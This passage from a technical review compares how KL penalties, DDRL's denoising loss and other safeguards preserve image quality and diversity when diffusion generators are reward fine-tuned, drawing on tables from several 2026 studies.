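The KL run in DDRL's image trial did worse than KL runs elsewhere. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* compares several methods for tuning the same generator on text rendering. The preference scores are for DrawBench's general prompts.

| Method | Text accuracy | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
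| Original | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.279 |
| Flow-GRPO without KL | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 | – |
| Flow-GRPO with KL | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 0.282 |
| AWM without guidance | 0.97 | −0.64 | 20.82 | 0.203 |
| AWM with guidance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 22.36 | 0.283 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 | 0.281 |

Here Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty reached a higher accuracy than any method in DDRL's trial, and all three preference scores ended slightly above the original model's. The KL run in DDRL's trial may have been weaker, or the difference may come from the choice of prompts. The original model's ImageReward is 1.13 in one study and 0.87 in the other, so the two must have used different prompts. If DDRL's trial scored pictures made for text-rendering prompts, the scores would have directly reflected the oversimplified captions, which general prompts might never reveal. Running both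 sets of prompts on the same checkpoints would distinguish these explanations.

AWM, which trains a model on its own generated images and weights their denoising errors by reward, had an ImageReward of −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it, at almost the same text accuracy. That difference is far larger than the one between DDRL and Flow-GRPO. When a comparison changes both the guidance and the safeguard, it is therefore easy to attribute the effect to the wrong one.

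Centered Reward Distillation itself uses a KL penalty towards the original model's guided predictions. It argues that the unguided model is much weaker, so a penalty towards it lowers image quality. With this change, the method learned to render text without falling below the original model on any of the three scores, and it needed no anchor data. This penalty would be a fairer comparison for a denoising loss on guided images, but the paper includes no run with a denoising loss on anchor data.

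### Fewer denoising evaluations and no prior fine-tuning

The DDRL paper reports only training rewards for the lower-compute schedule, which uses one denoising loss per rollout. Votes, or scores not used in training, would be needed to show whether this schedule protects quality as well as the full one.

Another experiment tested whether the denoising loss can replace the fine-tuning on high-quality examples that developers usually do before reward fine-tuning. The DDRL team fine-tuned a pretrained generator this way for 20,000 updates on 512 GPUs and then applied DDRL. They also applied DDRL directly to the pretrained model, using the same collection of examples as anchor data. The direct run reached a similar VideoAlign reward, and its denoising loss was 0.119, compared with 0.121 for the run with both stages.

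If the result holds, the mixed objective could teach a model from good examples while raising the reward, using far fewer videos. But most of a denoising loss is irreducible noise, so two models can have nearly equal losses and still differ visibly. The paper doesn't give the pretrained model's loss before either kind of training, so it's hard to tell how much the direct run learned from the anchor videos. It also doesn't report votes comparing the two final models. The saving in computing time is smaller than it may seem, because generating rollouts still took the largest share of that time in both cases.

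### The denoising loss as a warning sign

Voting on thousands of videos is too slow for routine use, so DDRL's developers suggest monitoring the denoising loss instead and treating a rise of more than 10% as a possible warning sign. They don't present this indicator as tested, and they don't say how many checkpoints they examined or how many bad ones stayed below the threshold. The $\beta = 0.1$ run would have been a natural test, but they don't report its denoising loss.

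Denoising loss isn't a fair measure for comparing DDRL with a KL penalty, because DDRL trains the model to reduce it. A low loss after DDRL training is about as informative as a high reward after reward training. Measuring the loss on fresh anchor images would rule out memorization, but the model would still have been trained to reduce the same kind of error.

The denoising loss is more promising as a diagnostic for methods that don't train on it. A developer using a KL penalty could set aside some photographs and compute the loss on them at each checkpoint. Reusing the same noise each time would remove much of the randomness and make small changes visible. A rise in the loss could still be harmless if it comes from a change of style that people want.

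The developers mention two other possible signs, a steep rise in reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation. Their own scores don't consistently support the second. For text prompts with the smaller model, DanceGRPO reduced the standard deviation on VBench from 0.027 to 0.022 but raised it on VideoAlign from 0.520 to 0.683.

### DDRL and KL penalties on Z-Image

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested DDRL independently of its developers in *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models*. They tuned Z-Image, a recent image generator, on GenEval, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a combination of preference scores, and compared DDRL with a weak KL penalty (coefficient 0.0001) and a strong one (0.01). Their training used DiffusionNFT instead of DDRL's original policy gradient. They used images from another generator, Qwen-Image-2, as DDRL's anchor data.

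In the table below, Laplacian variance measures how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, so it falls when fine texture disappears. DPG measures how well images match detailed prompts. MANIQA, like DeQA, is a network that rates image quality.

| Training reward | Method | Reward | Laplacian variance | DPG | MANIQA | DeQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Original, no guidance | – | 1,064 | 78.5 | 0.35 | 3.02 |
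| | Original, guidance of 5 | – | 1,279 | 86.0 | 0.53 | 3.92 |
| GenEval | Weak KL | 0.938 | 208 | 79.8 | 0.39 | 3.24 |
| | Strong KL | 0.952 | 331 | 83.3 | 0.35 | 3.17 |
| | DDRL | 0.923 | 542 | 81.8 | 0.50 | 3.64 |
| PickScore | Weak KL | 0.842 | 229 | 82.8 | 0.39 | 3.71 |
| | Strong KL | 0.830 | 443 | 82.2 | 0.35 | 3.47 |
| | DDRL | 0.814 | 732 | 82.8 | 0.51 | 3.77 |
| HPSv2.1 | Weak KL | 0.377 | 928 | 80.4 | 0.45 | 4.05 |
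| | Strong KL | 0.350 | 875 | 82.8 | 0.35 | 3.38 |
| | DDRL | 0.330 | 805 | 83.5 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| Combination | Weak KL | 1.456 | 755 | 85.8 | 0.41 | 3.87 |
| | Strong KL | 1.407 | 954 | 85.7 | 0.38 | 3.51 |
| | DDRL | 1.384 | 736 | 85.1 | 0.50 | 3.74 |

DDRL had the lowest reward of the three every time, but its gain over the unguided original was still between 85% and 96% of the strong KL run's. Zheng and colleagues describe its quality gains as uneven, and Laplacian variance, the texture measure, shows this. With GenEval, DDRL kept about half of the original's Laplacian variance, while the strong KL penalty kept 31% and the weak one 20%. The order was the same with PickScore, but DDRL kept the least of the three with the other two rewards. Laplacian variance also rises with noise, so it doesn't prove by itself that the surviving detail was realistic.

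Across the study's seven quality measures and four rewards, DDRL scored higher than the strong KL penalty in 20 of 28 comparisons. This is a moderate advantage, but DDRL also reached slightly lower rewards. Against the weak penalty, it won 17 comparisons, lost 9 and tied 2, with most of the losses under HPSv2.1 and the combination.

The anchor images may explain much of this advantage. The strong KL runs had MANIQA scores between 0.35 and 0.38, close to the unguided original's 0.35, as expected from a penalty towards that model. DDRL's scores were between 0.46 and 0.51, closer to the guided original's 0.53. Its anchor images came from a newer generator, so DDRL could learn from better-looking images than the unguided original would make. Comparing DDRL with a KL penalty towards the guided model would test whether the denoising loss adds anything further.

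Zheng and colleagues propose a safeguard that uses guidance and needs no anchor images. It adds fresh noise to the tuned model's current estimate of the clean image, then uses the frozen original to make two predictions, one with the prompt and one without. The difference between them gives the direction in which guidance would move the image, and the loss pushes the tuned model's estimate in that direction. Combined with the weak KL penalty, this gave MANIQA scores of 0.67 to 0.69 and higher rewards than DDRL on all four tasks. Some of the images may be too sharp, since their Laplacian variance reached 2,063 in one case, compared with 1,279 for the guided original. Zheng and colleagues didn't ask people to vote on the images.

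They also found that the effect depends on the generator. Training with the weak KL penalty gradually moved Z-Image against the direction of guidance. This didn't happen in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the new safeguard also helped less. Much of the favourable evidence for KL penalties, including Flow-GRPO's, comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the penalties may work somewhat less well in other generators than that evidence suggests.

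An outside group's version of a method may perform worse than the original. *GARDO*, which had beaten an ordinary KL penalty in its developers' experiments, reached the lowest reward on all four tasks here. Unsuitable settings could hurt DDRL's results in the same way. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes DDRL as validated at industrial scale, but the GPU hours and human evaluations it cites come from trials by DDRL's developers.

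### Other ways to use real or generated images

Some methods use real images without adding a denoising loss. Beltran-Velez and colleagues first corrected a generator with their classifier reward, which draws on real images, and then tuned it on a human preference reward. For a given preference score, its images stayed closer to real ones than those of a model tuned on preferences alone, and they were less oversaturated and less often too bright. This suggests using real images to repair a generator before reward fine-tuning. The study doesn't compare this approach with adding a denoising loss during the reward updates.

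In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the original model's images instead. They argue that the usual KL penalty restricts how the model denoises, while developers care about the finished images. Their method, DFR, adds a second reward computed from a whole group of images. In the main version, this reward is higher for an image that resembles the original model's images and lower for one that resembles the tuned model's other images for the same prompt, so it falls if the tuned model's images all become alike. They also keep a KL-type penalty for stability.

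Passaro and colleagues compared DFR with KL-tuned runs at equal reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. At a GenEval score of 0.95, the main version of DFR had 9% more diversity and took 7% more training time. On text rendering, a version that rewards diversity directly had 17% more diversity at an accuracy of 0.96. The largest gain was 29%. An ordinary KL penalty therefore loses some diversity that can be recovered at the same reward, as GARDO's results also suggested. DFR recovers part of it without a denoising loss, but the study didn't test a run with one.

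According to Centered Reward Distillation, training on self-generated images is expected to reduce the variety of a model's outputs, whatever penalty is used. The paper names a data anchor like DDRL's as a possible remedy but leaves it for future work.
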